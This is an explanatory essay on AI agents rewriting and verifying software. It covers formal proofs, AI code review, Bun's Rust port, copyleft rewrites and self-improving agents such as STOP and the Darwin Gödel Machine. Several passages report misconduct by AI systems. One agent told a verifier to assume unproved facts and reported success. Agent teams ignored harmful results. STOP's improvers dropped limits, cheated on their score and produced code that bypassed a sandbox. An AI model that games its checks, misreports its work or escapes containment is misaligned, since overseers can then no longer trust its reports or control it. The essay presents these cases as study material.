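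Suppose the list has 1.5 billion items and the key is in the upper half. On the second pass, `low` is 750,000,000 and `high` is 1,499,999,999. Their sum is too big for a 32-bit integer and wraps around to −2,044,967,297. Half of that is about −1 billion, and the program stops with an error because the list has no such position. Calculating the midpoint as `low + (high - low) / 2` avoids the problem.

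Bentley's proof assumed integers of unlimited size, but the program ran on integers with a maximum value. Some verifiers, such as Verus for Rust programs, require the programmer to prove that each sum fits in the machine's integers. Bloch concluded that a program has to be tested even after it has been proved correct. A test would have needed a list of about a billion items to expose the overflow, which few people would have tried in the 1980s.

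### Proving that the old and new code agree

In a rewrite, the old program can serve as the specification for a proof, as it can for tests. An *equivalence proof* shows that new(x) = old(x) for every permitted input x. For the two midpoint formulas, it takes one line, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down:

low + ⌊(high − low) / 2⌋ = ⌊(2·low + high − low) / 2⌋ = ⌊(low + high) / 2⌋

Both versions of the search therefore look at the same items in the same order, as long as the old sum does not overflow. The proof must assume that there is no overflow. Without this precondition it would rightly fail, because the fix deliberately changes what happens on very long lists. To prove equivalence, the programmer therefore has to list every old bug that the new code corrects.

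For a longer program, the proof needs an invariant that relates the two programs' variables after each pair of matching steps. This works best when the programs have the same structure, as in a mechanical port like Bun's. If they use different algorithms, as insertion sort and merge sort do, it is usually easier to prove that each meets a separate specification that allows only one output for each input.

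One way to verify a compiler, or any other program that translates code, is to prove it correct once for every program it might translate. Another is *translation validation*, which checks each translation separately and doesn't require trusting the translator. Suppose a compiler replaces `x / 8` with the faster `x >> 3`, which shifts the bits of x three places to the right. A validator uses a solver to search for an x that gives different results. The solver finds −1, since `−1 / 8` rounds to 0 in most languages and `−1 >> 3` gives −1, so the validator rejects the change. If the surrounding code guarantees that x is never negative, no such x exists and the change is safe.

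Translation validation suits AI agents better than verifying the translator, because nobody can prove that a language model always translates correctly, but it may be possible to prove that a particular translation is correct.

### CompCert and seL4

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers wrote a correctness proof for the translator. Its development took roughly 20 years, according to Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*. A 2011 study of compilers found bugs in an unverified part of CompCert but none in its verified optimisation stages, according to the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

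The other landmark is seL4, an operating system kernel, the part that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. It has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) explains that seL4's developers wrote an abstract specification of what each system call should do, then proved that the C code does it. The survey reports that this took about 22 person-years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives figures of 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is half a working day and 23 lines of proof for each line of code. At that rate, verifying the 535,496 lines of Zig in Bun would have taken about 1,200 person-years.

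### How agents write code with proofs

Agents write verified code in much the same way as they write ordinary code, except that the error messages come from a verifier. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, used this loop:

```
prompt = specification + "write the code and the proof"
repeat up to 5 times:
    answer = model(prompt)
    insert answer into the gaps in the specification file
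    if answer contains a banned shortcut or the verifier rejects the file:
        prompt = file + error messages
    else: stop, solved
```

The model isn't allowed to use commands that bypass the verifier. In Verus, `assume(false)` makes any statement provable, and in Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. The model also isn't allowed to edit the specification, since it could otherwise replace a hard postcondition with `true`.

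The language determines what the model has to write. *AlgoVeri* (2026) sorts the three most common languages into two groups. In Dafny and Verus, the model writes the code, invariants and intermediate claims, and an SMT solver does most of the reasoning. In Lean, the model writes the proof itself as a series of commands, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step.

Kan and colleagues found that agents could prove statements without a special method for finding proofs. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, one statement at a time, allowed up to 30 attempts at each, and accepted only proofs that passed the proof checker. The agent proved all 4,257 statements in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that do several things at once, and all 217 in a set about Rust's standard libraries. Earlier AI systems had typically proved between 12% and 48% of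 easier statements. Proofs of the Iris statements had already been published, so the model may have seen them in training. But it also proved all 72 statements that the researchers chose from those not yet ported to Lean.

### From 27% to nearly everything in a year

The benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues has 12,504 specifications, mostly for single functions that take fewer than 100 lines. Given a specification, a model had to write the code and the proof. These were the results in September 2025:

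| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 27% |

Agents have since solved nearly all the problems in several benchmarks of this kind. *VERINA* (2025) contains 189 Lean problems with separate tasks for code, specification and proof. In May 2026, Logical Intelligence (2026) announced a score of 100%, which the VERINA team confirmed. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that agents with no special tools solved between 93 and 100 of 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench, which come from real verification projects. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes agents that proved every theorem in a set of programming contest problems, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each.

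These tasks are easier than starting from nothing because somebody else has written the specification and often the code. Some may also come with helper proofs that a real project would lack. *SeVerus* (2026) points out this weakness in a benchmark of 849 Verus tasks.

For each of the 161 problems in *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an agent had to turn an English description into a formal specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification, write the code and prove the code correct. The best system in 2025 solved one problem. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, raised that to 59 and found that errors in the benchmark caused most of the remaining failures. The reference specifications were wrong for 80 of the 161 problems, as the CLEVER team agreed. A common mistake was to write "P and Q" where the problem meant "if P, then Q".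 No program can satisfy "P and Q" on an input for which P is false. When Claude Opus 4.6 worked from its own specifications, it solved 151 of the 157 feasible problems, although the agents also judged whether those specifications were right.

Larger programs are harder to prove correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) turned 43 real projects into Lean tasks with a total of 2,705 specifications. Agents had 90 minutes to write the code for each project and prove every specification. The best agent, GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. The specifications it failed to prove tended to depend on facts about the whole program, which an agent has to discover and prove first. Current agents would probably do better, because GPT-5.5 is an old model and some of the other agents were still writing when time ran out.

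In five cases, an agent made its work easier by replacing a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. The results were correct but would be useless in a rewrite meant to make a program faster. If speed matters, the developer has to measure it separately.

### Whole programs

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify all 6,657 lines of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used in teaching, in 102 days. The agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of proof, but the two researchers designed the overall method and the intermediate specifications. They found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

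If both researchers worked eight hours on each of those days, the project took about 15 minutes of human time per line, compared with about four hours for seL4. The two proofs establish different things, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much the time needed has fallen.

Their main theorem concerns what appears on the screen. For example, if the user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors in response. For this to be true, the scheduler, the file system, the memory protection and much else must work. But the theorem does not require the system to print anything, so a kernel that froze on startup would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point this out and suggest running xv6 to check that it prints. The proof also doesn't rule out one process reading another's secrets.

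Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents write about 76,000 lines of security software in SPARK, a form of the Ada language designed for verification. Supervising the agents on one encryption scheme took about six hours, while a junior developer had needed six weeks for a similar program. Some basic encryption routines are proved to calculate the right answer. Most of the rest are proved only not to fail in certain ways, such as reading past the end of a list. These limited proofs rule out many security holes, but they don't show that the program does what it should.

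The closest example to a rewrite is lean-zip, for which agents converted zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, into Lean. According to a June presentation by Lean (2026), the agents proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. This theorem alone does not show that lean-zip can replace zlib, because a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. The agents also proved results about the compression format, and the new version passed the test suite, which is separate evidence that it is compatible with zlib.

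### What a proof leaves unproved

A proof cannot show that the specification is right. One of Philipp's agents wrote a program for making secure connections that combined two pieces of data in the wrong order when it created encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because no specification covered the order. The mistake appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with OpenSSH, the standard software. In Sosso and colleagues' audit, Claude proved that programs met 34 reference specifications that were wrong.

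A specification can also be too weak to rule out incorrect code. If a sorting function's postcondition required only ascending order, a function that always returned an empty list could be proved to meet it. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* that a verification rate can be very misleading. They reproduced an earlier system that writes Dafny programs before converting them to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny had checked such things as whether they would finish, but not whether their answers were right. The agent was not cheating, since the example in its instructions had no postcondition either. The researchers' own system required a proof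 that each program met a postcondition tied to a separate specification, but 11% to 15% of the proved programs still failed hidden tests.

Agents sometimes cheat on proofs, as they do on tests. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some required facts, it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. Philipp banned this, and the agent began marking parts of the code as exempt from verification. Some code, such as the part that handles network communication, needs exemptions, so a person has to review each one instead of banning them all automatically.

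The proof checker can be wrong as well. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes a post by Lean's chief designer saying that the developers fixed the bug within an hour of the formal report. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that one defence is to check important proofs with several kernels written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. But the Lean (2026) release note on the fix says Kumar also showed how one false proof could exploit separate bugs in two kernels at once. Nobody is likely to do this by accident, but the risk matters more when the proof comes from an agent that has a reason to look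 for shortcuts.

Besides the checker, a proof's guarantee can depend on the compiler, the supporting software and the hardware. Someone who tested lean-zip with over 105 million generated inputs found no memory errors in the verified code. But a crafted 156-byte file could crash the program, because nobody had verified the part that reads archive headers. The same file exposed a memory error in the runtime that every Lean program needs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't have to trust the compiler, because they proved their theorem about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel. They still had to trust a mathematical description of the processor, and they found a bug in it.

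### Is verification now cheap enough for ordinary software?

Kleppmann argues that AI will soon make formal verification worthwhile for most software. Companies have avoided it because bugs usually cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. AI makes the proofs much cheaper, and the proof checker rejects any nonsense a model writes. AI also makes proofs more useful, since people can't review all the code that agents write. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) goes further, arguing that verification now saves money because it lets one person rely on the work of many agents. Its author designed a verified computer chip that way in a few weeks of evenings and weekends. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and several start-ups hope to verify ordinary software with Lean.

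The main objection is that somebody still has to write the specification. Kleppmann accepts this but thinks writing the specification is much easier than writing the proof. That is true of a compression library, whose most important property fits on one line, but less true of a program like Bun, whose users rely on thousands of details that nobody has written down formally. Agents can also help write specifications. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes formal specifications for C programs at about 62 cents each, while people took five months to specify and verify one program that reads security certificates. But a person still has to pick out the old bugs that such a specification would preserve.

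An equivalence proof would avoid most of that work, because the old code already specifies the details. But the proof needs an exact mathematical description of both languages. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) notes that even C has no single verifier that handles the whole language. The paper proposes giving up the complete guarantee and using an AI system that judges whether a program is correct and is right perhaps 99.99% of the time. That would be far more reliable than most test suites, if anyone achieved it.

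For now, verification looks feasible for the parts of a program that have short, clear specifications, such as parsers, data structures and encryption, where a bug can also do a lot of damage. For the rest, the practical way to check a rewrite is still to compare its output with the old program's on many test inputs.

Proofs also need maintenance. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a proof about copying data in memory that passed seven years ago but fails with the latest version of the verifier, even though the code is unchanged and still correct. Repairing it by hand would have taken several days that Ochem could never spare, so Ochem gave the job to an agent.

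## Reviewing, releasing and maintaining a rewrite

Somebody has to decide whether to release the new code, even when nobody has proved it correct and there is too much of it to read. Models did most of the reviewing of Bun's Rust code, though Sumner checked that they were catching real differences from the Zig code. The reliability of this kind of review depends on how many faults the reviewing model finds and whether it misses the same ones as the model that wrote the code.

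### How many bugs an AI reviewer finds

A reviewing agent receives a proposed change, can search the rest of the project, and writes a list of the faults it finds. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on 1,000 past changes from open-source projects and 800 from one large company. Each change contained a bug that people had found and fixed, but the agents were not told this.

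On the open-source changes, Claude Opus 5 described the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs that people found only after the merge and 79.6% of those that human reviewers caught before it. Adding it as a reviewer would therefore have stopped most of the bugs that people missed, but using it instead of people would have missed about a fifth of the bugs they caught. The researchers checked 40 bugs by hand and found that only 37 were real and detectable, so a perfect score may be impossible.

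A big rewrite is harder to review than these changes, which had a median length of 189 lines. Agents did worse on larger changes and on bugs that depended on distant parts of the program, and their scores fell by as much as 25.5% on the company's code. They seldom ran the code they were reviewing and were sometimes misled by comments in it. Prompting agents to explore the project raised scores by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more, while using several agents raised them by 4.7% at more than five times the cost.

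The test did not measure false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more detailed instructions can lead models to report faults in correct code. Bun's reviewers were told to assume the code was wrong, so they probably reported some faults in correct code too.

### When the reviewer shares the author's errors

Suppose two models each miss 10% of the faults in a program. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If they always miss the same faults, the second model adds nothing and both miss 10%. In between, the share that both miss is

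m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

where m is the miss rate of each model and ρ is the correlation between their misses:

| Correlation | Faults that both models miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.21 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

The 0.21 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who measured the average correlation between the errors of ten AI judges. They calculated that the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges, which fits the usual formula:

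10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

By the same formula, a hundred such judges would be equivalent to only 4.6 independent ones. The correlation could be quite different in code review, since these models were not reviewing code for bugs.

The author's and reviewer's errors are probably more correlated when both models come from the same developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this for models in general, and that more accurate models tend to have more similar errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that related models share training data and methods, and that a reviewer without a separate specification can only check the code against itself. A port has an advantage because the reviewer can compare the new code with the old.

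Models from different developers can also make the same mistake. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 people independently write the same missile-defence program and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which yielded 48 usable programs. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and a new reviewer may misread an ambiguous sentence the same way.

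Even so, redundancy helped a lot. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer of three programs, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 68% of the possible trios never failed.

### Choosing a different reviewer

AI reviewers on GitHub mostly check code from their own product. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) covers four AI reviewers and about 235,000 changes proposed by AI agents. In 88% of those changes, the author and the reviewer were the same product. There is no sign that reviewers are more lenient with their own product's code. Three of the four left 58% to 65% more comments on it than on other products' code, though more comments don't necessarily mean more bugs found.

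*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second review finds more errors when a different model does it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short programs, tutorials and scripts, then planted 150 errors in them. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 64 of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The mixed pair missed 43% of the errors, compared with the 36% expected if the two models' misses had been independent.

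The study is small, and it matched comments to errors automatically, mostly by line number and keyword. It used planted errors, so it can measure whether two reviewers overlook the same things, but not whether a reviewer shares the misunderstanding that led an author to write a bug.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) used the authors' real mistakes. One model wrote solutions to programming problems, and a reviewer could then change them:

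| Author | Reviewer | Faulty solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

Claude was the stronger author. Its reviews of its own work produced no net improvement, as one would expect if it missed the same errors when reviewing as when writing, but a weaker reviewer from another developer made the solutions worse. A reviewer's ability therefore seems to matter at least as much as its independence. Any change a reviewer makes also needs testing again, since the reviewer in the last row was four times as likely to break a solution as to fix one.

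### Teams that check less

In a large port, each agent sees only a few files, so perhaps none will take responsibility for a fault in how the parts work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested this with five Claude models. In one task, either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

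With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for the two weakest models. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. How a model's teams behave on one task is therefore a poor guide to how they will behave on another.

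The records of the sepsis runs suggest that the gap arose partly because teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they discovered fewer harmful results. When they did discover one, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 84% of the gap on this task, but much less on the news task.

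The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to edit any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Together, these changes raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only some models.

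A port doesn't usually involve such a direct conflict between safety and cost, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. But it would take little effort to make one agent responsible for running the whole program and fixing any problems, no matter who wrote the code.

### Bun from merge to stable release

In the three months between the merge and the stable release, the developers offered the Rust version as a *canary* build, an early version for people willing to put up with faults. Everyone else stayed on the last Zig version. A canary build limits the harm a bad fault can do, but it exposes rare faults only if enough people use it. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one session in 10,000.

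The 11 rounds of security review used Claude Code Security. Because Claude was again checking its own work, the rounds were probably worth much less than 11 independent reviews.

They also began fuzzing all of Bun's parsers around the clock. Their fuzzer is *coverage-guided*, meaning it keeps any input that reaches a new part of the code and tries variations on it. By July it had run the parsers 100 billion times, leading to about 15 fixes. Claude writes each fix and a person reviews it. Fuzzers are good at finding crashes, but they usually can't detect that a parser has misread a file unless they have a correct result to compare with, such as the old version's output.

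Sumner reports that Claude Code's typical startup time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds when it switched to the new version, and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the switch. Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy of Claude Code. The switch put the port on a very large number of computers, but Claude Code is only one application and uses only some of Bun's features.

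Prisma, which hosts web applications, tested the canary build for two faults it already knew about in the old Bun. Its service pauses idle applications and wakes them when traffic returns. On the old Bun, an application that woke up could go on counting dead database connections as live, so new queries waited forever. The old version also leaked memory. In a test that read the same file repeatedly, its memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 reads, while the canary build peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 reads. The connection problem also disappeared, and Prisma launched a public beta on the canary build. These tests are good evidence that the new version fixed the known faults, but weaker evidence that it introduced no others.

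According to the release notes Willison quotes, the stable release fixed over 2,900 issues and added many features. The notes mention the rewrite last. Combining a rewrite with so many other changes makes it harder to tell which change caused a later fault. Sumner's count of 19 regressions dates from July, so it excludes any that users of the stable version have found since.

### The trust that old code has earned

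A more general objection is that a rewrite throws away evidence that the old code works. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* argues that old code, whoever or whatever wrote it, has survived review, testing and years of real use, which new code has not. The essay cites Hyrum's law, which holds that once a program has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its documentation promises. Users might rely on its speed or on the order in which it lists items, which few test suites check.

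This is a good reason not to rewrite code that works, but a much weaker one when the code is known to fail, as Bun's was. Years of use had not made the old version safe for Prisma, because few other users paused their applications in the middle of a database connection.

A mechanical port also loses less of this trust than a program rebuilt from tests and documentation, because it keeps the way the old code handles rare cases. A team that wants a cleaner design could therefore port the code mechanically first, let people use it for a while, and then redesign it in small steps. Bun's developers are doing roughly this.

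### Keeping the new code in order

Agents will probably keep changing the code after its release. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such changes using RepoReuse, a benchmark of 75 series of five requests for new features in established Python libraries. The agent starts a fresh session for each request, but the code it wrote earlier stays in place. Each request is easiest to meet by calling existing functions.

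| | First request | Fifth request |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant library functions that the agent read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Series in which the agent had duplicated existing logic | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Duplicated code matters because someone who fixes a bug in one copy may not know about the other. Pass rates barely changed, so the tests did not reveal the problem.

Agents seem to have duplicated code at a steady rate, even though the figure in the second row rises. That figure can only rise, because a series counts as duplicated from its first duplicate onwards. If agents added a duplicate in 13.8% of the series at every request, 52% would contain one after five requests, which is close to the actual result. However, the share of their own earlier functions that agents used fell from 83.9% to 69.1%, although they opened nearly all of them every time. Showing them the full source code in the prompt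 barely helped, so lack of information wasn't the cause. The four models tested did not include the strongest from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

SlopCodeBench does include strong models. In each of its 36 problems, an agent writes a program and then extends it as new requirements arrive, with 196 stages in all. The agent gets a description and some examples but no tests. The best strict score on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* is 16.3%, by GPT-6 Astra, which passed every test, including those for all earlier stages, at 32 of the 196 stages. The strict score is harsh because one early mistake fails every later stage of the same problem. When only the current stage's tests count, the score is 31.6%, and for the core tests alone it is 69.4%.

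The benchmark also measures *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with many branches. It gives each function a weight:

weight = number of independent paths × √(lines of code)

A function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a weight of 200. Ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each also have a total weight of 200. A program made up of these 11 functions would have an erosion score of 0.5, because only functions with more than 10 paths count towards erosion. GPT-6 Astra's best run scored 0.56, but three runs of GPT-5.4 at the same effort setting ranged from 0.28 to 0.51, so small differences between models mean little.

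Both benchmarks suggest that code can pass its tests and still become hard to maintain, though neither tests how well agents maintain a large port under human supervision. A team could automatically search for duplicated code and functions that have grown too large, and have an agent clean them up before the next feature.

### Rewriting copyleft code

The last step before releasing a rewrite is to check that its owner has the right to release it. A *copyleft* licence lets anyone use and change a program, but anyone who distributes a modified version must do so under the same terms. A developer who wants different terms generally needs either permission from the copyright holders or new code that doesn't derive from the old, while one who ports the program and keeps the old licence needs neither.

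In March 2026, the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects a text file's character encoding, released a version that a coding agent had rewritten. The release replaced the LGPL, the copyleft licence the library had used for twenty years, with the much looser MIT licence. According to Moumoula and colleagues, the original author objected that people who had seen the old code could not escape its licence by rewriting it. The maintainer replied that JPlag, a plagiarism detector, had found at most 1.29% similarity between the two versions. JPlag converts programs to sequences of symbols, ignoring names and layout, and measures how much of the sequences consists of matching runs.

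Moumoula and colleagues tested whether a low similarity score shows that code was written independently. They gave agents the full source code of six copyleft projects and asked for rewrites from scratch. Of the 54 results, 42 scored below 25% similarity and six below 5%. Unrelated projects scored up to 10.5%, so chardet's 1.29% is consistent with independent code, but also with some rewrites by agents that had the original source.

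The scores also varied widely between repeated runs. Three runs of the same agent on the same project scored 48%, 2% and 39%. For every combination of agent and project, at least one run in three scored below 25%, so a developer could repeat the rewrite and publish the lowest score. A low score therefore does little to rule out copying, although a high score is still evidence of it.

*Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) made detection harder by having an agent turn each of 282 projects into written specifications and tests, then rebuild the program without access to the original. The best detector that could handle every case scored a pair of programs with a common source above an unrelated pair 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It ranked the correct source first among 20 candidates 22% of the time. But in only 1% of cases was the rewrite also more similar to the source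 than independent programs of the same kind were.

Hu and colleagues call this process laundering, but it resembles an accepted practice. In *clean-room* engineering, one team studies the old program and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the code writes the new program from that specification. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a court held that a rewrite produced this way did not infringe copyright. Here, however, the agent that rebuilt each program had already read the original. Neither experiment settles whether the law would treat such a rewrite as a copy.

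Because the finished code reveals so little about how it was written, Moumoula and colleagues recommend keeping the prompts, the session logs and a record of the files the agent could open. A developer could use one agent to write the specification and a second, with no access to the source, to write the program. But logs can't show whether the second model was trained on the original code, and it very likely was if the library has been public for twenty years.

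## Agents that change the software they run on

Sumner's agents ported Bun in May 2026 using Claude Code, which still ran on the old version of Bun, so they were writing a replacement for software they were running on. Without Claude Code, Sumner would have had to write a harness to keep 64 agents running. Claude Code has run on the new version since June.

This self-modification hardly improved the AI. Claude Code starts slightly faster, but the model writes the same code as before. Other software affects an agent's abilities and behavior much more.

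### Four layers

An AI system might rewrite four layers of the software it depends on:

| Layer | What it does | What a fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Executes the harness | Crash the agent or garble what it reads |
| Agent harness | Gives the model its tools, memory, instructions and limits | Mislead the model, or let it do something forbidden |
| Training and serving code | Produces the model and runs it for users | Change how the next model behaves, or spoil answers for everyone |
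| Monitoring code | Records what agents do and alerts people to misbehaviour | Hide faults and misbehaviour in the other three layers |

Faults in the runtime are usually the easiest to notice, because many of them stop the program. In one of Bun's 19 regressions, the Rust version crashed on text that should have had two bytes per character but had an odd number of bytes. The Zig version had ignored the last byte. Other faults are harder to notice. Another regression made a command that lists packages to update print the name `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`. A person would probably spot the typo, but an agent reading the list might look for a package that doesn't exist. Memory leaks can take days to cause problems. In the old Bun, a process that built the same small project 2,000 times ended up using 6.7 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.6 in the new one.

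A fault in the harness can change what the model does without causing any error. If a rewritten harness gives the model only the first 200 lines of a test log, and the failures appear later in the log, the model would proceed as if its code worked. A rewrite could also remove a permission check without anyone noticing.

A fault in training code can leave lasting effects in a model even after the code is corrected. For example, if a rewritten training script gave full marks to unfinished answers, the next model would learn to stop early. Serving code runs the finished model, so a mistake there can affect every user at once. AI systems already work on both kinds of code. AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by 1%, and OpenAI credits its model GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to cut the cost of serving by 20%, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort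 for every one workday*.

Monitoring code is probably the worst place for an unnoticed fault. When no alerts arrive, either the agents are behaving well or the monitor is broken. Somebody has to trigger an alert on purpose to find out which, much as a tester plants faults in a program to check its test suite.

The layers also depend on each other. Claude Code's permission checks run on Bun, so a bug in Bun could in principle break a check that nobody had edited.

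### STOP, a program that improves itself

Research on AI systems that rewrite their own harness dates back to at least 2023. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Given a slow sorting function, for example, it might return a faster one. Since the improver is itself a program, STOP has it improve its own code:

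Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model, which never changes. The improver's score, û, is the average score of the programs it produces on a set of test tasks.

The main test task was to predict labels for strings of ten bits. Each label depends on whether a hidden selection of the bits contains an odd number of ones, and some of the example labels are wrong. Average accuracy on new examples rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. A weak model can damage its own improver, which then presumably performs worse in the next round.

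One improver that had gone through four rounds with GPT-4 also beat the original on five tasks that played no part in its development:

| Task | Original improver | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Solving logic puzzles (3-SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Predicting labels, with no wrong examples | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Dividing a network in two (max-cut) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Comparing grids of text | 44.3% | 56.7% |
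| Assigning facilities to places | 20.6% | 22.1% |

GPT-4 came up with several standard search methods, including genetic algorithms. In early trials, the researchers wrote the limits on running time and model calls into the improver's instructions, but later versions of the improver dropped the limits and tried to cheat on the score. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, outside the code that STOP was rewriting. Some of GPT-4's code also bypassed its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

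### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP rewrote a short script. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to a complete coding agent. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. In practice, nobody can prove this about a coding agent. For example, whether a tool for running tests helps depends on how a particular model uses it. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore tries each change and measures the result.

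The starting agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. The search then works like this, in simplified form:

```
archive = [starting agent]
repeat 80 times:
    parent = pick from archive, favouring high scores and few children
    idea   = parent reads logs of its own test runs and proposes a feature
    child  = parent adds that feature to a copy of its own code
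    if child does not run, or can no longer edit code: discard it
    else: test child and add it, with its score, to the archive
return the best agent in the archive
```

This resembles AlphaEvolve's loop, except that the program being improved also writes the next version. Favouring agents with few children spreads the search across more agents. As a simplification, suppose an agent's chance of being selected is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children would have a weight of 10, while one that solves 30% and has no children would have a weight of 30, so the search would be three times as likely to pick the weaker agent.

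Testing is expensive, so it happens in stages. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug reports described earlier, each new agent tried 10 tasks to show that it could still edit code. Those that passed tried another 50, and the strongest tried 140 more. Polyglot, the other benchmark, has programming exercises in several languages. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and these were the results:

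| Benchmark | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, sample | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The last two rows show why the scores from a search are too high. The agent that scores highest on 50 tasks is likely to be lucky as well as good, and nearly a third of its improvement disappeared on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench result may be slightly inflated for the same reason, but luck on 200 tasks can't explain a gain of 30 points.

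The new agents could view part of a file by line number and replace a single passage. They also made several attempts at a task, taking earlier ones into account, and had another model pick the best. A human engineer could have thought of these features. The best agent scored about as well on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent designed by people.

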